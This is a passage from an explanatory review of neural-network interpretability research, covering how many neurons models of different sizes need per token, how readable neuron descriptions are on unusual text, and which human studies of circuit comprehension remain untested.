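*Media Monitor* also reports the first reactions to Cammarata's essay, all from before these studies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

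A later reply concerns how to count. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed still rose sharply. The same happened in three other families:

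| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models thus look simpler if one measures the share of neurons they need and more complex if one measures the number. The number matters more to a reader, who has to read about each neuron. At one second per neuron, roughly the time each extra line added in the experiments with aliens, reading about 286,000 neurons for a single token would take 79 hours. Readers usually have a narrower question, though, which a circuit of a hundred neurons may be enough to answer.

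The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active part of their model out of the pruning. With that part included, about 18% of the model's active neurons remained, instead of 7.8%. Both figures are consistent with the claim that individual neurons have one main function, a claim inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

Another objection is that neurons may be readable on ordinary text but much less so on unusual text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to make it misbehave. The post also proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than they could from reading the prompt alone. This is a sensible control for any forward simulation test, and neuron descriptions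 have yet to pass it on such texts.

### What people have and haven't tested

Steyvers and colleagues tested how length affects people, but measured only their confidence. In these studies, the human evidence about a network's internals is mostly researchers' own ratings of how interpretable the parts are. The assumption that smaller circuits are easier to understand comes from the experiments on rules and trees, and it may not hold for circuits. In those experiments, an extra line used words that the reader already knew or could quickly look up. But each neuron or direction in a circuit may be a new concept, and new concepts slowed people down far more than extra lines did.

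The effect of names is also uncertain. A label such as "Titanic" uses a concept that most readers have, so it might help where the arbitrary names in the alien experiments did not. But the label leaves out the steam engines, so readers who rely on it may mispredict the neuron's behaviour. Researchers could explain the same behaviour with a circuit of neurons and a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features, matched for faithfulness, and ask people to predict what happens when one part is switched off. They would have to vary the number of parts separately from their type, and include some readers who already know the concepts involved.
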